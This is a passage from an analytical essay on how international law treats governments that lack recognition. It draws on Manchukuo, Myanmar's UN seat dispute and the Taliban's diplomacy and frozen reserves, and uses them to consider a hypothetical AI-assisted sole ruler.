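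An objection to recognizing such a ruler could acquire legal force through self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status. The ICCT lists the denial of that right among the few absolute bars to accepting a regime as a government. The main precedent is Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965. The UN Security Council condemned the regime as illegal, and Hayyar treats the refusals that followed as an application of a legal duty rather than the ordinary political choice not to deal with a government. The precedent may not apply to a solo ruler, even one described as the smallest possible ruling minority, because Rhodesia was a colony under racial rule and states have not extended the precedent to ordinary dictatorships.

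Permanence might be a more immediate problem for a solo ruler. Machines could keep order for decades, but if they take commands from only one person, the government could end if that person had a stroke or lost a password. Monarchies dealt with the first problem by fixing the succession in advance. A ruler who named no successor, for fear of creating a rival, would give other states a defensible reason to doubt that the regime would last. This doubt would matter most soon after a coup, because an ousted constitutional government that maintains its claim keeps its legal status until the new regime has clearly defeated it.

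### Manchukuo and the need for independence

Crawford called independence the central criterion for statehood, and the standard example of a regime without it is Manchukuo. Japan's Kwantung Army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. In March 1932 Manchukuo declared its independence there, with Puyi, the last emperor of China, at its head. On paper it had what a state needs, including a large territory, some 30 million people, ministries and its own army, but Japanese officials held many of the important posts and Japanese troops kept the government in place.

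A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton reported in October 1932 that Manchukuo could not have come into being without Japanese troops and officials, and that local Chinese people regarded its government as a tool of the Japanese. League members agreed in February 1933 not to recognise it, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League a month later. A few countries did recognise Manchukuo, including El Salvador and Japan's later allies Italy and Germany, but it never gained general acceptance and collapsed when Japan was defeated in 1945.

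Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, had objected on a different ground before Manchukuo existed. In January 1932 he told China and Japan that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in breach of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which states had renounced war as an instrument of policy. This position, which became known as the Stimson doctrine, concerns how a regime arose, while the Lytton report was largely about whose decisions the regime carried out. A regime could fail on only one of these points, since foreign invaders might install a government that later ran its own affairs, or a lawfully elected president might become someone else's puppet.

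The modern bar on recognising governments that come to power through a foreign state's illegal force follows Stimson's reasoning. It would apply to a solo ruler whom a neighbouring state had put in power with its drones, but not to one who bought machines abroad and used them at home. Manchukuo had many human officials, but they did not help its legal status because the important ones answered to Tokyo.

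### When a supplier becomes the real ruler

A country can depend on others in ordinary ways and still be independent. *Micronations* notes that very small states hand some of their powers to neighbours and remain states. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) report that technology produced 17.7 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2024 and argue that the country's performance now depends closely on the policies of a few global companies, yet Singapore is still regarded as a state. The British jurist Ian Brownlie proposed a high threshold, under which a state lacks independence only if foreign control systematically and permanently overrides its decisions on a wide range of major policy.

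Singh and Reuel write that AI companies can resist governments by refusing orders, threatening to move elsewhere, or keeping their models closed so that officials cannot inspect or control them. Their analysis is political and offers no legal test. These powers mainly help a company bargain in a country with human police, but an AI-run state might depend on the company's product for its policing.

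Suppose a solo ruler orders the arrest of a newspaper editor, and the police systems refuse because their foreign developer has forbidden arrests of journalists. One refusal would embarrass the ruler but prove little, since human officers sometimes refuse orders too. But if the developer's engineers regularly decided from abroad whom the machines may arrest, or could give the machines orders that the ruler could not cancel, the ruler's position would look much like that of Puyi, the emperor of Manchukuo under Japanese control.

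By this reasoning, chips that the ruler has bought and runs at home pose little legal difficulty, however hard they are to replace. A rented model in a foreign data centre poses more, because the company can switch it off and a ruler who knows this may give way on many things. Yet giving way under pressure is still a decision, and governments often do it when they depend on foreign fuel or loans. The legal problem would begin when the supplier was making the ruler's decisions rather than just influencing them. This boundary is inferred from Brownlie's threshold and the Manchukuo case, because no tribunal has considered an AI supplier.

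Lawyers developed the independence test with foreign states in mind, so it is unclear how it would apply to a software company. If a foreign government directed the company, the test would apply with little adjustment. If the company acted for itself, no settled rule would apply. The nearest historical parallel is the British East India Company, which had a private army, collected taxes and governed territory, but it held its powers under a British charter. A modern software company might have no such link to a government. Outsiders might also be unable to tell who held final control over the machines, and they would probably presume that an established state was still independent until someone showed otherwise.

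### Who answers for the machines

A government also has duties, and other states will want to know who is responsible when a machine does harm. The usual guide is the set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Under them, a state commits an international wrong when conduct attributable to it, meaning conduct that counts as its own, breaches one of its international obligations.

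Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's rank or function. Article 5 extends this to people and bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and Article 8 extends it to people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for what an organ does in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its authority or ignores its orders.

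If the sole ruler of an AI-run state orders a border drone to shoot a farmer on the neighbour's side, the killing is an act of the state, because the ruler is an organ of the state and the drone is a weapon. Attribution is harder if nobody ordered or foresaw the shot. If a border guard had fired it on duty, Article 7 of the articles on state responsibility would make it the state's act. But a drone is not a person, and it is doubtful whether it is an "entity" in the sense of the articles, so the ruler's lawyers might call the death an accident for which no organ was responsible.

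To close this gap, *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about AI agents that would refuse to break treaties, argues for an "evolutive reading" of the Commission's articles. This reading adapts old terms to new circumstances, so that the acts of AI agents count as acts of the state that deploys them. The article says legal personhood for the agents would be unnecessary and might do harm. The proposal is a scholarly argument, and the article accepts that it would require a modest development in the law. It is still the most likely outcome, because otherwise a state could shed its responsibilities by replacing its border guards with machines.

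Even if the shot were attributed to the state, the neighbour would still have to prove that the drone caused the death and that the shot breached an obligation. Proving causation may be difficult because, as Marques (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, machine-learning systems often work through complex models whose internal processes are hard to follow. He was writing about cyber operations, where investigators may struggle even to identify the system involved, whereas a drone leaves wreckage that could help them identify it.

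If a foreign company operated the drones from abroad using governmental powers that the ruler's law gave it, Article 5 would attribute its conduct to the ruler's state. The company's home government might also be responsible if it had directed the operation.

None of this depends on recognition, and the ICCT adds that a successful insurgency is also responsible for violations it committed before it won. If one person used machines to take power by force, the country would therefore be liable for violations committed with them during the fighting.

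## Myanmar: who holds the UN seat

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and has run the ministries, the central bank and the air force ever since, but it has never had its own ambassador at the United Nations in New York. In December 2026 Kyaw Moe Tun still held that post. The elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi had appointed him, and he refused to serve the generals. The generals did represent Myanmar at the UN's main court in The Hague, which found in November 2026 that the country had committed genocide.

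### How the credentials procedure works

A country keeps its UN membership after a coup, but the coup can start a dispute about who speaks for the country. The United Nations handles such disputes through credentials, the document naming a state's representatives. Under rule 27 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, only a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can issue credentials, which go to the Secretary-General.

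At the start of each yearly session, the Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine member states, which its president proposes. By custom, China, Russia and the United States belong to it, and the other six places rotate. For the session that opened on 8 September 2026, the Assembly chose the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu for those six places, according to the United Nations transcript (2026).

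The committee usually meets once, in late autumn. It can accept or reject a delegation's credentials, or put off the decision. It then reports to the Assembly, which makes the final decision. Both bodies normally decide by consensus, but any state can call for a vote in the Assembly, where a simple majority decides, according to *Myanmar’s Representation in the United Nations* (2021), a briefing by SAC-M, a group of independent experts. The process takes ten to twelve weeks, during which the existing ambassador can stay. Under rule 29, if another member objects to a delegate, that delegate keeps full rights until the Assembly decides.

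The UN Credentials Committee accepts incomplete paperwork when nobody disputes a seat. Only 86 of the UN's 193 members had sent formal credentials when it met on 1 December 2021, according to its *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2021). Another 105 had sent copies, letters or diplomatic notes. The committee accepted all 191 on the understanding that the missing originals would follow. The remaining two members, Myanmar and Afghanistan, each had two claimants to their seat.

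Under rule 27, the committee normally checks that the proper official has signed a delegation's credentials. When two groups claim the seat, it cannot tell whose foreign minister is the proper official until it knows which group is the government. The Assembly addressed this problem in Resolution 396 (V) of December 1950, when rival governments claimed China's seat. Britain had proposed effective control as the test, and Cuba had proposed a longer list that included the population's consent. The Assembly adopted neither and recommended only that members consider such disputes in light of the UN Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". It added that other UN bodies should take the Assembly's position into account, but that this position would not in itself affect any member's direct relations with the country concerned.

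### Cambodia after 1979

The 1979 dispute over Cambodia's seat showed the Assembly's freedom under this resolution. That January, Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, and installed a new government that soon controlled most of the country. The Khmer Rouge, under whom well over a million people had died, kept some territory and camps near the Thai border. In September the Credentials Committee voted 6 to 3 to accept the credentials of the Khmer Rouge government, Democratic Kampuchea, and the Assembly agreed by 71 votes to 35, with 34 abstentions.

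China, the United States and Cambodia's non-communist neighbours opposed Vietnam's invasion, and many governments that voted for the Khmer Rouge said they were refusing to reward the invasion, not endorsing Khmer Rouge rule. Democratic Kampuchea kept the seat for about a decade, from 1982 as part of a wider coalition. The seat gave the exiles a voice and helped them attract foreign support, but it did not restore their control of Cambodia. The new rulers controlled the country but could not gain the seat while most other states objected to how they had taken power.

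### The ambassador in New York

Kyaw Moe Tun broke with Myanmar's new rulers on 26 February 2021, when he urged other countries in a speech to the Assembly not to legitimise the coup. The military dismissed him from the civil service the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). The military named his deputy, Tin Maung Naing, to replace him, but the deputy resigned. It then chose Aung Thurein, a former colonel. Meanwhile, politicians who had won the 2020 election formed a rival administration, the National Unity Government (NUG), and Kyaw Moe Tun spoke for it.

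In August 2021 American prosecutors charged two Myanmar citizens with plotting to injure or kill the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun. According to the charges, one of them said that an arms dealer in Thailand had hired him, and that the dealer sold weapons to Myanmar's military. The plot failed, and the ambassador kept working under American police protection.

Myanmar's ambassador in London, Kyaw Zwar Minn, did not keep his post. Like the ambassador at the UN, he had criticised the coup and defied the generals' attempt to dismiss him. In April 2021 his deputy locked him out of the embassy on the military's behalf. Britain condemned the military's behaviour but accepted formal notice from the military-run foreign ministry that his posting had ended. The British government had to decide alone whose notice to accept, whereas the UN decision belonged to the whole membership, which could leave the existing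 ambassador in place by doing nothing.

Diplomats already serving abroad could be an early problem for a solo ruler who came to power in a coup. Automated coercion might make every official in the capital replaceable, but it would not reach an ambassador in New York, who could keep the seat until other states agreed to remove him. A sitting president who seized sole power would mostly avoid this problem, because the ambassadors would already be his own appointees.

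### Six years of deferral

In August 2021, the committee received two letters naming different representatives for Myanmar. The foreign ministry, by then under military control, sent one on the 18th, and Kyaw Moe Tun sent the other three days later. On 1 December the committee's chair, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden, proposed deferring the decision, and the members agreed without a vote. The Assembly did the same the following Monday. The existing ambassadors would therefore "remain in place for the time being", according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*.

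According to Dawn, the committee had earlier put off a decision on Afghanistan's seat when the Taliban first ruled the country, between 1996 and 2001, which left the seat with the ambassador of the government they had overthrown. In December 2022 the Assembly postponed the decision on Myanmar's seat for a second time, again without a vote, as Cyprus Mail reported in *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). Similar decisions followed in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

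According to its reports, the Credentials Committee deferred its decision on Myanmar in 2021, and in 2024 it postponed considering the matter until later in the session. It did not accept or reject either side's credentials. Kyaw Moe Tun has remained ambassador because nobody has replaced him, whereas the Assembly accepted the credentials of Cambodia's exiles. People on both sides of the argument often misdescribe the committee's decisions. The entry *United Nations Credentials Committee* calls them rejections of the military's claim, and 191 civil society groups, in a statement published in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), welcomed a decision to "retain the credentials" of the ambassador.

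Deferral keeps Kyaw Moe Tun in the seat, but his position is somewhat precarious. In September 2021 diplomats told reporters that China, Russia and the United States had an understanding that he could stay for the time being if he did not speak in that month's debate among world leaders. He withdrew from the list of speakers. He has spoken often in less prominent meetings. According to an NUG statement reprinted in Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025), he gave 76 speeches during the session that opened in September 2024. He gave another 48 in the first three months or so of the next session, 42 of them in the Assembly's main committees.

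He has also cast Myanmar's votes. In June 2021 he voted for an Assembly resolution calling on all states to stop arms from reaching Myanmar, which passed by 119 votes to 1 with 36 abstentions. In March 2022 he voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although the generals in Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, had publicly defended it.

### Why nobody forces a vote

The committee acts without voting, so its reports contain little about what each member wanted, but a member can put a disagreement on record. In 2021 the United States dissociated itself only from the acceptance of credentials from Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela. It did not comment on the deferral on Myanmar. China and Russia didn't either, although both supply Myanmar's military with weapons and could have pressed for a vote.

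သုတချမ်းသာ (2026), writing in Burmese for the Myanmar news organisation DVB the day after the 2026 decision, quoted a pro-democracy campaigner's explanation for the Chinese and Russian silence. The campaigner argued that the military would lose heavily if all 193 members voted, which would embarrass its two backers and give the NUG a legal victory as Myanmar's government. A yearly deferral avoids both results and leaves China and Russia with something the generals still want from them. This is the view of the military's critics, and neither China nor Russia has confirmed it, but it fits what both have done on the committee.

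Western governments have their own reasons to like deferral. The United States has supported Kyaw Moe Tun's place at the UN without recognising the NUG as a government. Formally accepting his credentials would make that position harder to explain, and accepting Aung Thurein's would give the generals the seat, which Washington does not want.

The committee does not routinely withhold seats from military governments. In 2024 officers who had taken power in coups ruled Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Mali and Niger. The UN Credentials Committee's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) lists all five among the countries whose credentials the committee accepted without a vote. That year it had rival letters from only two countries, Myanmar and Afghanistan, and it postponed its decision on both. As in Barber's cases, the disputes arose where an ousted elected government still claimed the seat.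 Having no rival claimant may therefore help a ruler win the seat more than a good record would.

The generals' nearly six years without the seat are poor evidence that they do not control enough of Myanmar, although သုတချမ်းသာ cites people who think those years prove it. Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case applies here, because nothing in the committee's reports suggests that its members looked into who controls the country. Cambodia's Vietnamese-backed government held most of its country and still lost the vote. The people cited may still be right that the generals lack enough control, since a civil war has taken large areas from the military and, by the authorities' own figures, their election covered only 80 per cent of the country.

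### The 2026 election and the attempt to remove him

The generals tried to strengthen their claim by holding an election in three phases between 28 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Pro-democracy groups and many foreign governments did not regard the election as free or fair, and the NUG still traced its mandate to the 2020 election. DVB, which is critical of the military, had predicted in 2025 that a government produced by such a vote would be unlikely to gain recognition at the UN.

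A military-backed government took office in 2026. On 13 September, five days after the new Assembly session opened, it announced that it had revoked Kyaw Moe Tun's status. The military had already sacked him in 2021, so the announcement added little in law. The government accused him of misusing the mission's money and property while working with the NUG, which he denied. It also said it was seeking legal action against him through Interpol and American agencies. AsiaOne noted that his position at the UN had not changed, because the committee had not decided who represents Myanmar.

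DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reports that the committee deferred the matter for a sixth year on 2 December. The Burmese article describes this decision, too, as made by consensus, so China and Russia again did not block it. Some accounts say the Assembly made the decision the same day, but in earlier years the Assembly approved the committee's reports separately. In 2025, for example, the committee's report was dated 25 November and the Assembly approved it on 12 December.

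Fujimori's election of November 1992 helped him more abroad than Myanmar's election helped its rulers, but he already spoke for Peru. Myanmar's rulers needed an election to help them replace the person in the country's UN seat. To do that, they had to persuade governments that disliked them to act, while their critics only had to prevent a decision.

### Who spoke for Myanmar in The Hague

In November 2019 The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). It accused Myanmar of breaching the Genocide Convention in its army's 2016 and 2017 operations against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Several hundred thousand Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Aung San Suu Kyi led the defence at the first hearings. After the coup the military appointed Ko Ko Hlaing, the minister for international cooperation, as its agent, the person who conducts a state's case before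 the Court.

The NUG objected, telling the Court that Kyaw Moe Tun was Myanmar's proper representative and that it was withdrawing the country's preliminary objections, the arguments that the judges should not hear the case. The Court nevertheless let the military's team argue those objections at the hearings in February 2022. Joan Donoghue, then the Court's president, said at the opening that the parties to such cases are states, "not particular governments".

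The judges rejected all the objections that July. They were unanimous on three and voted 15 to 1 against the argument that The Gambia could not sue because the alleged genocide had not specially affected it. They upheld the Court's jurisdiction by the same margin. The military's representatives returned to defend Myanmar when the Court heard the main case in January 2026. On 19 November the Court found that Myanmar had committed genocide through its military's "clearance operations", a term Burma Campaign UK takes from the army.

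The Court has not explained at length why it heard the generals, but its procedure makes the result less surprising. It has no credentials committee and no yearly review of who represents a state. A government names an agent, and the Court then deals with that agent. The military controlled the foreign ministry through which Myanmar had been conducting the case, so it kept the existing connection to the Court. Myanmar's ambassador in New York, who was already in post and opposed the military, likewise kept the connection to the UN.

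Resolution 396 (V) asks other UN bodies to take account of the Assembly's attitude, but this did not help the judges because by February 2022 the Assembly had only put off a decision. Excluding the military would also have raised a problem of fairness, since Myanmar would have had either no defence or one from the NUG, which did not want to contest the Court's jurisdiction. The Court can decide a case when one side fails to appear, but a judgment is harder to dismiss when the accused state has argued its case.

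Other international bodies have handled the conflict in their own ways. The military's foreign minister signed the credentials that the International Atomic Energy Agency received in September 2021, and an agency committee had to review concerns about them, according to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (2021). The same thing happened a year later. When the UN's trade and development body met in Geneva in October 2025, two rival delegations sought to represent Myanmar, and it accredited neither while the Assembly's committee had not yet decided, according to UNCTAD's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2025). In February 2026, the authorities in Naypyidaw complained that the UN Human Rights Council had discussed their country without letting them take part.

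Representing Myanmar in The Hague was a mixed benefit for the generals. They could challenge the evidence and put their version of events on record, but the judgment binds Myanmar under any government, including the NUG if it took power. A solo ruler in a similar position could send a very capable legal team, perhaps made up largely of AI systems, but would still have to answer for what the state did before and after the takeover.

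### The money in New York

Within days of the coup, the military had already lost access to about $1 billion in the Central Bank of Myanmar's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On 4 February 2021, someone acting in the central bank's name tried to move the money out. Reuters revealed the attempt a month later. Citing people familiar with it, Reuters reported that the Fed's safeguards stopped the transfer at first, and that American officials then stalled until President Joe Biden issued an order on 10 February giving them legal authority to block the money indefinitely.

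Myanmar's military controlled the central bank and had installed a new governor. But the country's dollar reserves were entries in the books of an American institution, which had to carry out any transfer instruction before money moved. Even complete control of the central bank would not have let the military move the money itself, and better paperwork would not have helped once the US government had decided that the generals should not have the funds.

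The United States blocked the account under its own sanctions powers and did not need a UN decision. The credentials dispute cannot explain the loss, because the attempted transfer came three weeks before Kyaw Moe Tun's speech and six months before the two rival letters. The opposition did not gain access to the money either, because Washington had not recognised the NUG as Myanmar's government. Who may lawfully draw on a state's foreign accounts is a separate question, which courts have examined most closely in the case of Venezuela.

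### What the lost seat cost

Without the seat, the military has mainly lost votes, access and prestige. It cannot sponsor resolutions in the Assembly or answer its critics from Myanmar's chair, and for almost six years the country's official representative has called for its defeat. Its delegates also face doubts elsewhere in the UN system that they might have avoided if the Assembly had accepted them. Other losses are harder to attribute to the missing seat. The World Bank stopped paying out money for its projects in Myanmar after the coup, and Western governments imposed sanctions, but both would probably have happened even if Kyaw Moe Tun had obeyed his orders.

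The generals also kept ties with neighbouring countries despite not holding the UN seat. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) barred their leader, Min Aung Hlaing, from its summit in October 2021 because he had not carried out a peace plan agreed with the group that April. But he attended a summit of Bay of Bengal countries in Bangkok in April 2025 and met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Tianjin that August. Thailand kept buying Myanmar's natural gas, and goods still crossed the Chinese border, though the fighting affected that trade more than events at the UN did.

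Tom Andrews, then the UN's special rapporteur on human rights in Myanmar, reported in May 2023 that the military had imported at least $1 billion worth of arms and related materials since the coup. By his count, suppliers in Russia provided about $406 million of this, suppliers in China $267 million and suppliers in Singapore $254 million. The Assembly's resolution of June 2021 had asked states to stop this trade, and Myanmar's ambassador had voted for it, but such resolutions are not binding. A binding embargo would have to come from the Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes.

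The seat has not protected people in Myanmar from these weapons, as the 191 groups acknowledged when they celebrated keeping it. DVB reported in early December 2026 that 63 military airstrikes had killed at least 100 people in the two weeks since the genocide ruling.

Decisions by individual supplier countries made a difference. After Andrews published his figures, Singapore's government investigated the companies involved, and he found that exports of military goods from there fell from about $110 million to about $10 million in a year. Trade through Thailand roughly doubled over the same period, to more than $120 million, which made up for part of the loss. An AI-run state that bought its drones, chips and spare parts abroad would also be vulnerable to such decisions. Its ruler could go without a UN ambassador for years, as Myanmar's generals have, but might not last as long if several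 suppliers did what Singapore did.

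## Afghanistan: control of a country without recognition

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, control far more of Afghanistan than Myanmar's generals do of Myanmar. They captured Kabul on 15 August 2021, and no rival has held a significant part of the country since that September. Their officials collect customs duties at the borders. After they banned opium poppies in April 2022, the area under cultivation fell by about 95 per cent in a year. They would easily meet the traditional test of effective control, yet by late 2026 only Russia had formally recognised them as Afghanistan's government.

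Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognized the Taliban's first government, which ran most of the country from 1996 to 2001. Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist movements at the Washington Institute, an American think tank, still judged it far more isolated than the present one, which deals regularly with dozens of countries.

### Ambassadors without recognition

Russia recognised the Taliban in July 2025, and President Vladimir Putin accepted their ambassador's credentials on 15 January 2026. China, the UAE and Uzbekistan had already accepted Taliban ambassadors in 2024 but have not formally recognised the Taliban government. IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia, over inclusivity* (2026) lists five countries whose ambassadors have presented their credentials, or copies of them, to Taliban leaders in Kabul: China (September 2023), Uzbekistan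 (November 2024), the UAE (November 2025), Qatar (December 2025) and Belarus (November 2026). Russia is not listed, probably because its ambassador was already in Kabul when the Taliban arrived.

The number of Afghan embassies in Taliban hands is less certain. In 2024 the Taliban said they controlled about 40 embassies and consulates, ten times the number of countries that have accepted an ambassador from them. The numbers differ because a lower-ranking diplomat can run an embassy and a consulate does not need an ambassador. At some missions, staff appointed by the old republic began taking instructions from Kabul.

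Accepting an ambassador normally implies recognition, but lawyers treat recognition as a matter of intention, so a government can accept one and say that it does not intend recognition. When President Xi Jinping received the Taliban's ambassador in January 2024, China's foreign ministry said that recognition would follow once Kabul had dealt with other countries' concerns. Other governments keep a greater distance. According to IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026), the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha, Qatar, and Belarus, Nicaragua and Norway have appointed ambassadors who live outside Afghanistan. Some European governments use special representatives instead of ambassadors.

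A country may accept Taliban diplomats to meet a narrow practical need. Germany wants to deport some Afghans, and it needs Afghan officials to confirm their identities and issue travel papers. *The Taliban's Foreign Policy*, an analysis from Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service, says Germany accredited Taliban-appointed diplomats in 2025 partly to make deportations easier. The Taliban named four more for Berlin and Bonn in November 2026. *Taliban Appoint Four More Diplomats to Germany* (Rahmati, 2026) described the four as still seeking visas, while Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026) says German officials call the arrangement technical cooperation and deny that it amounts to political recognition. Belgium also gave visas to five Taliban representatives for talks with European officials about returning failed asylum seekers.

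Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* reported in August 2026 that migration, trade and security had drawn a growing number of governments into direct contact with Kabul. Officials from all five Central Asian states met in Kabul in April 2026 as they looked for trade routes to the south. A solo ruler who controlled a similar route, or whose citizens were seeking asylum abroad, could expect similar visits. Control of the territory is enough for this kind of contact, because foreign officials need someone who can open the road or take back the migrants.

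Control of Afghanistan has not been enough to give the Taliban the country's UN seat. The General Assembly has repeatedly deferred a decision on who holds it, so Naseer Faiq, a diplomat of the fallen republic, still runs the mission in New York. In September 2026, for the sixth year in a row, no Afghan delegate spoke in the Assembly's annual debate, according to *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026).

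### Five years of announced meetings

Zelin's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy*, published by the Washington Institute in August 2026, is the most detailed record of the Taliban's foreign contacts. It counts 3,651 diplomatic engagements, with 103 countries and other entities, that the Taliban publicly announced in the five years after they took Kabul. The yearly number rose from 387 in the first year to 952 in the third, which ended in August 2024, and was 844 in the fifth. Zelin puts the peak in late 2024 and thinks the Taliban have since been deepening old relationships because few new partners remain. They dealt with 37 countries for the first time in their second year but only three in their fifth.

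Iran had the most engagements over the five years, with 494, followed by China (432), Turkey (394), Qatar (347) and Uzbekistan (316). China's yearly total fell from 135 to 46 after the third year, while India went from almost no contact to 39 engagements in the fifth. Pakistan's total fell from 86 in the fourth year to 33 in the fifth, as it and the Taliban came to open hostilities. Western countries' share of all engagements fell from about 16 per cent in the first year to 5 per cent in the fifth. According to Zelin, they withdrew deliberately after the Taliban barred girls from secondary school and women from many jobs.

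All these figures come from the Taliban's own announcements, so they are limited evidence. A courtesy call also counts as much as the signing of a railway agreement. Zelin found that mentions of women in the announcements fell from thirteen in the third year to two in the fourth, but the Taliban could have left even a long discussion of girls' schools out of their summary of a meeting. The fall in the Western share is more reliable, since the Taliban had strong reason to publicise meetings with Western officials.

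### What the Taliban gave in return

Zelin concludes that other governments gave the Taliban all this without obtaining major concessions on women's rights or on ties with al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. The UAE signed a memorandum for $10 billion of investment, Kazakhstan committed $500 million to a railway, and Russia signed a military-technical agreement in May 2026. These governments wanted secure borders, transit routes and minerals, and attached no conditions on the issues that matter most to the West. The Taliban freed some detained Americans after talks with Washington. But in August 2026 the foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, told an interviewer that the closure of girls' secondary schools was "temporary", the same word the Taliban had used in 1996.

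Zelin sees this as a reason to attach conditions to what the Taliban still lack. Their regional partners cannot supply enough capital, so Muttaqi has asked for American money for roads, dams and mines, and for the US embassy in Kabul to reopen. Zelin wants Washington to publish conditions for the UN seat. The Taliban would have to open schools and universities to girls and women, with UN agencies verifying enrolment, let Afghan women work for the UN and charities, and extradite foreign fighters. He also wants sanctions exemptions to be narrow and to expire unless the Taliban meet stated conditions, because Washington would lose its leverage if it lifted every restriction.

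Many Western governments already hold a version of this position. They have demanded human rights reforms before they will consider recognition, according to AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026). Over five years of these demands, the Taliban have added restrictions on women, including a ban on medical training in December 2024. Zelin's data show that unconditional engagement achieved very little, but not that the Taliban would have accepted conditions. The movement's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, may value the bans more than anything Washington could offer him.

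Zelin acknowledges that keeping away has also left Western governments with almost no regular access to the officials who set Afghan policy. Governments could still defend non-recognition as a refusal to endorse the Taliban's treatment of women, whether or not it changes anything, but that is different from arguing that it gives them leverage.

### The central bank's reserves

When an American-led coalition drove the Taliban from power in 2001, Afghanistan's central bank, Da Afghanistan Bank, had $90,000 in foreign exchange. By June 2021 it had over $10 billion in assets, mostly from foreign donors, and kept about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. These figures come from *Havlish v. Taliban* (2025), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled on who may have the money. The US Treasury blocked the account on the day Kabul fell. Eight days later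 the Taliban appointed a new acting governor and demanded the $7 billion at once. The US government refused, even though the Taliban controlled the central bank's offices and staff.

The American government's legal position was that the reserves belong to the Afghan state, and that a regime it does not recognise as the state's government has no right to them. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Use of Afghanistan's Foreign Reserves to Satisfy Judgments Against the Taliban* explains that the American government also warned that a looser theory of ownership might expose American property abroad to similar claims.

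Someone still had to give instructions about the money. American law lets the Federal Reserve take instructions from a person the secretary of state has certified as a foreign state's accredited representative. In 2022, without recognising an Afghan government, the secretary certified two Afghan economists, Anwar ul-Haq Ahady and Shah Mohammad Mehrabi, and gave them joint control of half the money, $3.5 billion. They moved it to an account in Switzerland under a new Geneva foundation, the Afghan Fund, whose board also includes American and Swiss representatives.

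By January 2025 the fund had made no payments on Afghanistan's behalf. Investment income raised its assets to $4.11 billion by the end of that year, and its trustees approved a disbursement policy only in June 2026, according to the Afghan Fund (2026). SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, reported that American officials and board members have said the fund will not pay for humanitarian or development aid. *Do Afghan lives matter?* (Niland, 2026) called on the fund to recapitalise the central bank. The United States says it will support returning the money when the bank can show that it is free of political interference, has proper controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and has accepted an outside assessment and monitor. The Taliban have appointed loyalists to run the bank, which makes the first condition very hard to meet.

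The other $3.5 billion stayed in New York, where victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and their families have tried to collect it. They hold court judgments against the Taliban for sheltering al-Qaeda, and argued that the Taliban's takeover of the central bank had made the bank's money available to pay those judgments. Faiq (2024), whose government the Taliban had overthrown, opposed them in *Motion for Leave to File Brief Supporting Affirmance*, a request to file in support of the lower court's refusal to hand over the money.

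The appeals court also ruled against the victims in August 2025. The United States recognises no government of Afghanistan but still recognises the state, so the central bank has a foreign state's immunity. An American terrorism law can override that immunity when a bank is an instrument of a terrorist group. But the judges held that the relevant date was 15 August 2021, when the Treasury blocked the money, and that the bank was not the Taliban's instrument on that day.

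In March 2026 the full court declined to rehear the case, although five judges wanted to. One of them, Richard Sullivan, wrote in his dissent (*Havlish v. Taliban*, Second Circuit) that his colleagues had confused diplomatic recognition with immunity in a civil suit. Another, Steven Menashi, argued that the bank was no longer an organ of the Afghan state because the Taliban had installed their own officers and barred women from working there. The law blog TLB's *Havlish v. Taliban* (2026) criticised this view because courts normally treat state control of a bank as a reason for immunity. The victims have now turned to the Supreme Court. In October the attorneys general of about 30 American states backed them (30 according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026), 31 according to Rahmati's *31 US States Back 9/11 Victims Seeking $3.5 Billion in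 Frozen Afghanistan* (2026)).

By Menashi's reasoning, the Taliban's firm control of the central bank would make it easier for their creditors to take Afghanistan's money. An AI-run state might be more exposed to this argument than most dictatorships. If the ruler's AI systems ran the central bank and no official could refuse an order, a creditor's lawyer could argue that the bank and the ruler were the same.

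The Taliban are still asking for Afghanistan's frozen reserves. In November 2026 their economy minister, Qari Din Mohammad Hanif, raised the issue with the head of the UN mission in Kabul, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan's frozen reserves* (2026).

### Separating recognition from sanctions and aid

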